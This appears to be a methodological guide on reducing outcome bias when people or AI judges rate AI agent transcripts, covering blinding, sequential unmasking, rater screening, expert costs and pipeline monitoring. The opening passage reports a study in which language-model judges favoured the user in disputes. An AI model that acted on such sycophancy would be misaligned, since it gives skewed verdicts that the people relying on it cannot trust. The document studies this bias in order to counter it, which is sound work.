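Withholding a result from a model is easy, and safer than telling the model to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested blinding on disputes in which the user was one of the parties and models tended to favor the user. Each model received the answer of a blinded copy of itself, which had read about "Person D" and "Person Q" and could not tell which one was the user. The two models followed the blinded answer in 85% and 79% of cases, but some bias towards the user remained. The study tested bias about who was asking, not about how a decision had turned out, but its results suggest that teams should use the blinded judge's rating directly rather than let an informed model decide whether to accept it.

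Deleting the verdict may not hide it completely. Yan and colleagues gave their blinded judge transcripts that included the agents' own trial runs, which could reveal how a test had turned out.

A model's outcome effect is also much easier to measure than a person's. A team can have the model rate the same transcript in separate sessions with a reported success, a reported failure or no result, without its earlier ratings carrying over. Nakayashiki's experiment used about 124,000 requests and cost $543. A comparable test of human raters could require more than a thousand people.

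As with the radiologists who had to reach a consensus, averaging several AI judges leaves any error they share:

typical error of the average = √(shared error² + individual error² ÷ number of judges)

Suppose every judge deducts one point too many after a failure, and each also has an individual error of about 1.5 points. The typical error is about 1.8 points with one judge and 1.1 with nine. Adding more judges cannot reduce it below one point.

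Repeated answers from a single model are especially likely to share errors. Mohammadi found that taking a majority vote among three answers from the same judge tripled the cost without a measurable gain. In 32 of the 42 cases where the vote missed a false promise, none of the three answers had flagged it. Different models can also share a weakness. All six judges that Li and colleagues tested showed one when they were given reference answers or scoring guides. But the outcome effect differed greatly between models in Nakayashiki's experiment, so a team should measure it for each model before adding that model to a panel.

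Panels of people and models can share errors too. An expert who hasn't seen the result can learn it from the rating of an AI judge that has. A blinded AI judge is more useful because when it disagrees with an expert who knows the result, the team has a reason to look at that transcript again.

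## Hiding or delaying the result during rating

Hiding the result from raters is the most reliable protection available against outcome bias, but it is harder with people than with models, because people talk to colleagues, remember earlier cases and guess. A team that can't hide the result has four weaker options: show raters the result only after they have recorded a score, ask them to explain how the run could have ended differently, hold them accountable for their reasoning, or warn them about the bias.

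### Removing the result

A rater who doesn't know how a run ended can't mark it down for failing, so Plaum and colleagues used physicians who had read no ending as their baseline. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested whether delaying information works as well as withholding it. They taught 308 people, most of whom had never assessed anyone's risk, to use a short questionnaire that predicts reoffending from a person's age and criminal record. Participants applied it to a fictional man convicted of rape and learned that it put his risk below average. They then said whether their own estimate would be lower, the same or higher.

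Some participants also read details that the questionnaire doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim:

| When participants read the extra details | Share who departed from the questionnaire's result |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the questionnaire | 76% |
| After using it, but before giving their own estimate | 72% |

Almost everyone whose estimate differed from the result gave a higher one. Withholding the details made a moderate difference (d = 0.40), while delaying them made practically none. The 48% illustrates that blinding removes only the influence of what it hides, since people tend to overestimate this kind of risk anyway. The details concerned the man's character, not an outcome, so the study is indirect evidence about outcome bias. Participants in the delayed group also hadn't committed to an estimate before they read the details. The experiment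 therefore suggests that delay doesn't protect a final judgment, but it didn't test whether an earlier judgment would have been worth keeping.

Evidence from experts comes from scientific peer review, where reviewers normally see a study's findings along with its methods. Science News' *Journal bias* describes a trial in which more than 200 trained reviewers received one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods sections were identical, but one version reported a positive finding and the other an equivocal one. Reviewers strongly preferred the positive version and rated its methods higher (8.24 against 7.53). Each version contained five planted errors, and reviewers caught an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the equivocal one.

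A reviewer could defend wanting to publish a positive finding, but the finding doesn't affect how many errors the paper contains. The reviewers apparently checked for errors less carefully when the finding was positive. Someone rating an AI agent's transcript may do the same after seeing that all the tests passed.

Some journals have tried hiding results during review. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) announced a pilot at *BMC Psychology* in which editors and reviewers first assess a paper's rationale and methods without seeing its results. It was published too early to include evidence on whether the pilot improved decisions.

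### Showing the result later

Forensic scientists have developed the most detailed procedure for delaying information. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), the first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the crime-scene print so that they better fitted Mayfield's.

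Sequential unmasking aims to prevent this kind of circular reasoning by controlling the order in which an examiner sees information. A 2008 letter, *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed it for DNA evidence, and *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed a version called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first describes the crime scene trace without seeing the suspect's sample. After seeing the sample, the examiner can revise that description only within limits and must document every change (*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*). A later extension covers other kinds of evidence. The examiner starts with whatever information is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*.

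Ulery and colleagues recorded what 170 practicing examiners changed when they worked in this order. Each examiner compared up to 22 pairs of prints, marking the features of a crime-scene print before the software revealed a print from a known person. In 90.3% of the matches they declared, examiners had added or deleted features after seeing the known print. In the study's only false match, the examiner had added almost all the matching features during the comparison.

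Many of the changes were probably improvements. Examiners judged some crime-scene prints good enough only to rule a person out. When they then compared such a print with another from the same finger, they changed their minds and correctly declared a match in 26% of cases, compared with 1.8% in earlier research that did not require examiners to mark features. Marking features may have made them notice real detail, or encouraged them to keep looking until they had enough to declare a match.

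Every examiner in the study worked in the same order, so it can't show that the order prevents mistakes. According to a review described in Open University's *CSI*, research on bias in forensic examiners often has small samples, no measure of accuracy and no control group. The case for sequential unmasking is still based more on its logic than on trials. But a record of changes lets a supervisor pick out cases like the false match for a second opinion.

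A rater might also stick to a score she has already recorded. *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 108 researchers who reviewed an invented computer science paper. One group saw a chart that had frozen at a point where the paper's method seemed to achieve almost nothing. After this group submitted its scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed the reviewers the working chart with a much better result, and let them revise their scores.

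The revised scores were no lower than those of researchers who had seen the working chart from the start. If you picked one score at random from each group, either was equally likely to be higher. This is reassuring, but a technical fault gives people an easy excuse to change their minds. Raters may be more reluctant to change a score when doing so means admitting they missed something.

Together with Oberlader and Verschuere's finding, this suggests that a rater's second score will be close to the one she would have given if she had known the result all along. The main reason to delay the result is to get a first score that it couldn't have influenced, so a team that collects both scores but uses only the second gains very little from the delay.

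### Asking how the run could have ended differently

Raters who already know the result can try to explain how something else could have happened. This approach reduced clinicians' hindsight bias in a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which they gave a reason for each competing diagnosis. *Hindsight Bias*, the review by Roese and Vohs that describes the experiment, does not give the size of the reduction.

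The wording of the question matters. Roese and Vohs point out that imagining a different ending can increase hindsight bias if it draws attention to one satisfying cause, as when someone thinks an athlete would have won if she had trained harder. "What should the agent have done to pass?" invites that kind of answer. A better question is "How could these same steps have led to a pass?" A rater might answer that a test was unreliable or covered a case nobody had mentioned to the agent. After a success, the rater should explain how the same steps could have failed.

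Unlike most of the alternatives, this method is supported by evidence from experts. But the clinicians were estimating probabilities, and a rater who accepts that a failed run could have succeeded may still mark it down for failing.

### Accountability and warnings

There is little direct evidence that holding raters accountable reduces outcome bias. In Van Sassen and colleagues' study, supervisors wrote down their reasons before scoring a second time, and the outcome effect hardly changed, but nobody asked them to defend those reasons. If a team wants to try accountability, the person checking the scores should also be blinded to the result, so that raters gain nothing by agreeing with it. Raters should also know before they start that they will have to explain their scores.

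Warnings are the easiest option to implement and have the least consistent effects. Oberlader and Verschuere cite a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, in which evidence that a judge had ruled inadmissible still influenced jurors' verdicts after they were told to ignore it. Some jurors may have disobeyed on purpose, since inadmissible evidence can be true. *Hindsight Bias*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, describes an experiment about a city that took no precautions against a flood. Among people who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, compared with 56% of those who were also warned about hindsight bias.

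Asking people to ignore what they know worked better in other studies. The students in Weber and colleagues' study reacted much less to a new offense when they were told, in one sentence, to ignore it and why. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) found that people who had estimated a probability with the outcome in mind lowered their estimate when they next had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. People can evidently set aside some of what they know when the request is clear. A warning is easy to add, so a team might as well include one that explains why the result shouldn't count, but the team shouldn't rely on it.

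### How to blind an agent transcript

Suppose a team wants to blind the bug-fixing transcript from the opening example.

1. Someone who won't be rating, or a script, makes a separate copy for the raters and keeps the full log out of their reach.
2. Cut the copy just before the final check. Here it would end with the edit to the function. Cut successful and failed runs at the same point, because a log that stops early only after failures gives the result away.
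3. Delete any remaining test verdicts and reward values. They can also turn up in file names, status lines, error codes and other people's comments. Keep the results of tests that the agent ran while it was still working, because its later decisions depended on them.
4. Delete the agent's own claims of success, such as "the bug is now fixed." If the team also wants to know whether the agent reported its work honestly, someone else should rate that separately.
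5. Mix successful and failed runs, and tell the raters that the batch contains both. A rater who knows that every transcript came from an incident report doesn't need to see a test result.
6. After each rating, ask the rater to guess the result, say how sure she is, and explain what made her think so.

The tests the agent ran along the way can reveal how the run ended, as they may have for Yan and colleagues' blinded judge. If so, the team can release the transcript in stages and have the rater score each important decision before she sees what followed. This is slow, so it makes sense only for a few decisions per run.

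Raters who recognize good work should guess the hidden result better than chance, because good work succeeds more often, so a better-than-chance score doesn't by itself show that the result leaked. Suppose 70% of an agent's work is sound, and that sound work passes its tests 90% of the time and unsound work 60%. The team shows raters equal numbers of passed and failed runs. A rater who could tell sound work from unsound perfectly, but had no other clue, would guess the result correctly about 70% of the time. If raters are right 90% of the time, the transcripts are probably leaking the result, or the raters can see exactly which test will fail. The raters' explanations for their guesses should show which of the two is happening.

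### Why blinding may work less well for experts

Blinding may hide less from an expert than from a novice, because the expert may be able to infer the result. An experienced programmer might see from the edit alone that the code will crash. She might also recognize the project and remember how its developers fixed the bug, or notice that the log looks like one from a failed run.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Assume that raters react to their own guess as strongly as to a reported result, and that half the runs passed:

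remaining outcome effect = full outcome effect × (2 × share of correct guesses − 1)

If the full effect is 2 points, a novice who guesses the result correctly 55% of the time would still have an effect of 0.2 points, and an expert who is right 80% of the time would have an effect of 1.2 points. These figures assume that raters react to a guess as strongly as to a report, which is pessimistic because most people probably react less to a guess. Part of the expert's remaining effect would also be fair, because she should give a low score to an edit she can see is broken. A team that compares blinded experts with blinded novices should still compare their guesses.

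Experts may also object to blinding. *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, a global survey of forensic examiners, found that fewer than half supported blind testing, while most thought they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower. It may help to present blinding as routine rather than as a judgment on anyone's integrity.

### Keeping both scores

Suppose a rater reads the blinded transcript and gives the agent's reasoning 7 out of 7. She then learns that two tests failed and changes her score to 5. The team should save both scores, with her reasons, and prevent her from editing the first. The same change can mean very different things:

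| Record | Correction | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the result | 7 | 7 |
| Result shown | Two tests failed | Two tests failed |
| Score after the result | 5 | 5 |
| Reason for the change | The edit crashes on empty files, and the agent had read a file saying that they occur | Skipping the check now looks careless |
| What the rater knew at first | She had overlooked the crash | She had seen the skipped check and thought it acceptable |

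The change is a correction if the test failure helps the rater name a real flaw that the agent could have avoided with the information it had. It is contamination if she has learned nothing new about the reasoning and only feels worse about a choice she had already accepted.

A failure can justify a small drop in score even if the rater can't find a flaw. On the scale used earlier, where scores follow the rater's confidence that the work is sound, an expert who is 95% sure would give about 6.7, which rounds to 7. With the success rates assumed above, a failure should lower her score to about 6. If she lowers it to 5 without naming a flaw, the drop is about one point too large.

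If a rater lowers a score after seeing the result, naming a specific flaw doesn't prove that the change was a fair correction. In a study by van Sassen and colleagues, supervisors found more faults in identical reasoning after a bad outcome, and most of their criticisms were specific. One check is to show the transcript and the alleged flaw to another rater who doesn't know the result. If the second rater agrees that it is a flaw and would take off as many points for it, the lower score is probably fair.

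Even genuine corrections can create an outcome effect across a dataset. If raters look for missed flaws only after failures, failed runs will lose points for flaws that go unnoticed in successful ones. Similarly, the peer reviewers caught fewer planted errors in the positive paper. Raters should therefore recheck successful runs too, with the same instructions. If there isn't time for that, the team should use the first scores to judge reasoning and the corrections only for debugging.

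*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used a similar two-stage design. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, then saw an AI judge's scores and comments and could revise their own. Where the researchers left the AI's scores unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This may overstate the benefit, because the researcher who decided on the correct scores had also seen the AI's comments.

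Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones. The experts could partly tell the false scores from accurate ones (their agreement ratings had an AUC of 0.77). They were reacting to another opinion rather than a result, but the method would work for results too. If a rater lowers her score after a failure that the researchers invented, she can't have learned anything about the work from that failure.

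### What blinding costs

The most obvious drawback of hiding the result is that it removes evidence about flaws raters can't see. Without the failed tests, the rater in the example would have left her score at 7 and nobody would have learned about the crash. The loss is greater when the work is too long or difficult for raters to check. Collecting a second score recovers most of this evidence but takes more of an expert's time.

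Raters also learn less if they never find out what happened. A programmer who overlooks crashes on empty files will keep overlooking them. After the scores are final, the team can release results in batches, along with any flaws other raters confirmed, so that she learns what she missed and not just which runs failed.

Some work can't be separated from its result. If an agent's task is to keep changing a program until it runs fast enough, each measurement is both a result and the basis for the agent's next decision, so the work wouldn't make sense to a rater without the measurements. In a conversation, the user's last message may reveal whether the advice worked. Editing also can't hide the result when the work is a proof of a well-known theorem, because graders already know the theorem is true. But a team could mix in some false statements with plausible arguments, so that graders can't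 assume the conclusion is right.

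## Choosing and testing raters

Blinding helps with any kind of rater, so the main reason to pay for experts is that they can see flaws other people miss. A team can test whether its own experts are also less influenced by outcomes.

### Which tasks need experts

A layperson can judge whether a chatbot was polite, or whether an agent deleted a file the user had told it to keep. But she probably can't tell whether a proof skips a necessary case, or whether a database change will lose data, however long she looks. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), a study of how development teams work, calls expert input especially valuable in specialized domains. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) left crowdworkers out of its comparison because they might not label specialist data well enough.

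Both judgments are reasonable, but a team can check them for its own task with a small trial. It could take 20 sound pieces of work, plant a known flaw in half of them, hide all the results, and ask a few experts and a few laypeople to find the flaws. If the laypeople find nearly as many as the experts, the task doesn't need experts. If both groups miss most of the flaws, hiring experts won't solve the problem, and the money would be better spent on more tests or better tools.

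Sometimes experts are needed only to write the rules that raters follow. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, found that untrained people who describe videos often confuse zooming with moving the camera, and may call a shot of a whole person a close-up. These people could see the video but didn't know the terms. Over a year, more than 100 professional video creators helped define over 200 visual features. Each has examples and decision rules meant to help both professionals and non-professionals label it consistently.

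*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on training AI models for professional work, describes a similar approach to legal and tax research. For each research task, specialists wrote yes-or-no questions meant to be clear enough for another professional in the same field to score an answer without knowing the niche. This replaces a specialist with a generalist from the same field, so it doesn't show that laypeople could do the scoring.

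Specific questions may also reduce outcome bias. "Did the agent run the tests after its last edit?" has a definite answer, but a rater asked "Was the agent careful?" may be tempted to judge by the result. An overall score is riskier still, because a failed test could dominate it. When Chen and colleagues asked experts which quality had mattered most to their impression of a report, the experts often named the one with the most damaging flaws.

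Experts should write the questions before they see any runs, or the questions may favor whatever happened to work. The team should then test the questions, because written rules don't always work. In Kumar and colleagues' study of supportive conversations, an hour of training did not bring crowdworkers up to the experts' level. Knowing the outcome changed how obstetricians read heart traces even when they had a published guideline.

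Suggestions from an AI system might help laypeople notice more, but they can also replace laypeople's own judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions, meaning that their labels moved towards the suggested ones. It left open whether domain experts would anchor less. Until someone tests this, both laypeople and experts should record their own view before they see a suggestion.

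### A screening test for outcome bias

A team can measure each rater's outcome effect with 40 transcripts whose quality it has already settled:

1. Choose 20 sound and 20 unsound transcripts that could plausibly have ended either way. Senior experts should agree on their quality without seeing any results.
2. Cut each transcript before the final check and add a line reporting the result. Label half the sound transcripts and half the unsound ones as successes, and the rest as failures.
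3. Swap all the labels for every second rater, so that each transcript is a success for half the raters and a failure for the other half.
4. Ask the raters to score the agent's reasoning from 1 to 10. Then subtract each transcript's average score across all the raters, so that nobody's result depends on which transcripts were better.
5. For each rater, subtract the average for failures from the average for successes. The difference is that rater's outcome effect.

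Some of these labels will be false unless the team restarts an agent many times from the same point and it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Each label is then true of some run. If the team uses false labels, it should tell raters when it hires them that some test material contains altered details, and explain afterwards what it changed. It should also keep these ratings out of the training data.

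Suppose a rater's scores vary around each transcript's average with a standard deviation (SD) of 1.5 points. The rater scores 20 transcripts under each label, so the standard error of the outcome effect is:

1.5 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.47

A rater with a measured effect of 1.1 points could therefore have a true effect anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.0. That is too imprecise to justify rejecting one person, but it is good enough for comparing groups. Suppose true effects also vary between raters, with an SD of 0.5. The measured effects in a pool of raters will then have an SD of:

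√(0.5² + 0.47²) ≈ 0.69

To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two pools at the 5% level, the team needs:

raters per pool = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.69² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 30

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This design needs far fewer people than the 560 per group required when everyone rates a single transcript, because each person provides 40 scores. Detecting a quarter-point difference would still take about 120 raters per pool.

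The test is less useful for picking individuals. Nearly half of the variation in measured effects is noise, so if a team kept the half of its raters with the smallest measured effects, the average true effect would fall by only about 0.3 points. Testing each rater on 160 transcripts instead of 40 would increase that reduction to just under 0.4 points. Hiding outcomes from the same raters could remove most of the effect without dismissing anyone.

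A good rater has a small outcome effect and also scores sound transcripts much higher than unsound ones. A person who gives every transcript a 5 has an outcome effect of zero but is useless as a rater. The team should therefore use the same 40 scores to compare each rater's average for sound transcripts with their average for unsound ones.

Laypeople are usually less sure of their ratings, so a larger outcome effect among them may be partly justified. Before comparing experts with laypeople, the team should therefore have both groups rate some other transcripts without seeing the outcomes and say how confident they are.

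### Experts who see results or laypeople who don't

A team may have to choose between experts who will inevitably learn the result and laypeople who won't. As with panels of AI judges, averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. If n people rate each item, the typical size of the error in their average is given by:

mean squared error = bias² + SD² ÷ n

Suppose the experts have an SD of 1 and a shared bias of 0.5 points, so that success raises their scores by half a point and failure lowers them by the same amount. The outcome effect is then one point. The blinded laypeople have no shared bias but are less consistent, with an SD of 2.

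| Raters per item | Experts who see results | Blinded laypeople | Blinded experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The experts who see results and the blinded laypeople do equally well when 0.25 + 1 ÷ n = 4 ÷ n, which gives n = 12. The experts do better than the laypeople with fewer than 12 raters per item and worse with more. Blinded experts do better than both groups with any number of raters. Many projects use only two or three raters per item, so on these figures they should prefer experts even if they can't hide the result.

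These inputs are only illustrative, and the most doubtful one is the laypeople's bias of zero. Laypeople share blind spots, so if none of them can see that an edit will crash on empty files, even the average of a thousand ratings will be too high. With a shared bias of 0.3 points, it would take about 19 laypeople per item to match the experts who see results, and with a shared bias of 0.5 points, no number of them would be enough.

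A team can estimate the real figures from the screening test. The outcome effect measures how much results bias raters, and blinded scores on transcripts of known quality show raters' blind spots. The comparison could easily differ between two tasks in the same project, such as checking an agent's code and checking whether the agent was honest with the user.

### What expert raters cost

Experts and laypeople don't cost the same, so comparing equal numbers of them can be misleading. Advertised rates for AI work vary widely, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026), and listings from Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median rate for the whole market in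 December 2026.

| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Emergency physicians | $100–200 | Mercor |
| Financial advisers | $90–150 | InvestmentNews |
| Software engineers who use AI agents | $70–110 | Mercor |
| All AI training work (median) | $50 | AITraining.jobs |

Advertised rates don't show what most people earn. Mercor claims its professionals earn an average of more than $95 an hour. Some specialists cost much more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts labeling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour, and the headline of an Advisor Perspectives article gives a rate of $1,000 (*Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, 2026).

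Higher pay doesn't guarantee a better rater. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, lists advertised rates for law, medicine and finance that range from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Differences in the work or the required qualifications may explain some of that gap, but it is too wide for a team to treat pay as a measure of skill.

Chen and colleagues warn that qualified people are often scarce in any one narrow specialty. The total supply looks much larger. A feature by Josh Dzieza, quoted by beSpacific, reports that about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, and that Scale AI, another data company, claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. But a team that needs someone to check a tax opinion can't use most of those graduates.

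Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour, a layperson costs $20, and both work at the same speed. For the price of one blinded expert, a team could hire five blinded laypeople. With the figures used above, the expert's mean squared error would be 1.0 and the laypeople's 0.8, so the laypeople would be slightly better value, again assuming they have no blind spots. Experts are better value for work whose flaws laypeople can't see. If laypeople have a shared bias of 0.3, experts become the better choice once the team can afford three of them per item, and with a shared bias of 0.5 they are better at any budget.

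Screening a rater with 40 test transcripts takes ten hours if each transcript takes 15 minutes. At $95 an hour, that is $950 per rater, or $28,500 for a pool of 30. Using a script to hide results from raters costs much less, so a team with a small budget should do that first. Screening makes more sense for a large project, or one where raters are bound to find out the result.

### What to look for besides credentials

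Recruiters mostly advertise for credentials. For example, a listing described in InvestmentNews sought experienced advisers or people with a recognized financial or accounting qualification to audit how an AI system builds portfolios and plans retirements. Such credentials are evidence only of domain expertise.

Practice in the exact task is a better guide for choosing raters. Chen and colleagues advise matching raters to the work by specialty, since an experienced cardiologist may not be competent in oncology, and a tax lawyer may know little about securities. They warn that a poor match can cause disagreements that nobody can resolve. When people rate an AI's work, the match should include the activity as well as the subject. Someone who reviews other people's code every day is probably a better choice for rating a coding agent than someone who only writes code.

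Experience in evaluation is also worth looking for, though the evidence that it reduces outcome bias is weak. Forensic psychiatrists' judgments of their colleagues' care varied less with the outcome, but chance could explain the difference. A team shouldn't pay much more for such experience. It is a sensible way to choose between candidates who know the subject equally well, particularly if it included judging cases without knowing how they ended.

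The measured outcome effect is the most direct evidence because it comes from the task the rater will do, so it should count for more than a candidate's assurance that results don't influence her. But 40 transcripts give only a rough measurement, so a team should act on it only when the effect is very large or further testing confirms it.

Chen and colleagues also recommend a calibration round before the main work. Raters first score a small batch independently, then discuss their disagreements, and the team revises the instructions. The batch should be full of difficult cases, because easy ones won't reveal where raters interpret the instructions differently. If two raters can't agree, a neutral expert decides, so that the more persistent rater doesn't win by default.

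This is good advice for making raters consistent, but it could also spread outcome bias. One person who knows that a run failed can persuade everyone else that its reasoning was poor, and the revised instructions may then carry that opinion into every later rating. Everyone in the calibration round, including the neutral expert, should therefore be blinded to the outcomes.

The instructions need checking too. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in language research, in which 77% of the guidelines had at least one of eight common faults, such as ambiguous definitions or an unclear scale. A team rating AI work should also check that the instructions specify whether raters may use the result, and for which questions.

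### Monitoring a live pipeline

A rater who passes the screening test may still drift later, and a software update can start showing outcomes to raters who were supposed to be blinded. The simplest safeguard is to keep mixing test transcripts into the normal work. Suppose raters produce 4,000 scores a month, including 200 for test transcripts, half labeled as successes and half as failures. The estimated effect of outcome labels on the group's scores would have a standard error of about 0.21 points, giving the team roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 points within a month.

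To assess individual raters, the team should combine several months of scores. After 160 test transcripts, the standard error for one rater falls to about 0.24 points, which is small enough to identify a rater with an unusually large effect.

Another way to check raters for outcome bias, without invented labels, is to restart an agent several times from the same point. The steps before that point are then identical in every run, and different raters can score them in runs that ended differently. If the steps score higher on average in the runs that passed, the result is influencing the ratings.

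On ordinary work, process scores should correlate somewhat with success, because good work succeeds more often. With the rates assumed earlier (70% of the work is sound, and sound work passes 90% of the time and unsound work 60%), a perfect rater's verdicts would correlate with the results at only about 0.35. A correlation of 0.8 would suggest that raters are mostly repeating the result, unless the agent's tests are much more informative than assumed.

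Other patterns deserve a closer look, though most of them can have a harmless cause:

| Warning sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Process scores track success on matched work | Chance, if there are few runs | Whether file names, comments or the rating tool reveal the result |
| Agreement between raters rises suddenly | Clearer instructions | Whether a recent update exposed results to everyone |
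| Raters list many more faults in failed runs | Failed runs really do contain more faults | Whether blinded raters find the same faults |
| Second scores fall after most failures | The failures exposed real flaws | Whether raters named a flaw they had missed |
| Second scores hardly ever change | The raters had already found the flaws | Whether they lower a score when a test exposes a serious flaw they had missed |

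The last of these matters because people can also give a result too little weight. A few test transcripts should contain a serious flaw that only the final check exposes. A rater who sees that check fail and does not lower her second score is ignoring good evidence.

When a warning sign appears, the team should look for leaked results and unclear instructions before it blames the raters. It should also check what it pays them for. Cen and colleagues used screening, training and incentives to keep their annotators accurate. A bonus for finding planted flaws would encourage accuracy, but a bonus for agreeing with colleagues or with the final result would reward outcome bias.

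Test transcripts also become less useful over time, because raters remember them and discuss them with each other. Chen and colleagues freeze their test questions so that later comparisons use the same material, but regularly retire those that have become too easy and add new ones. A team that replaces its test transcripts should use the old and new sets together for a month. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the measured outcome effect came from the raters or from the new transcripts.
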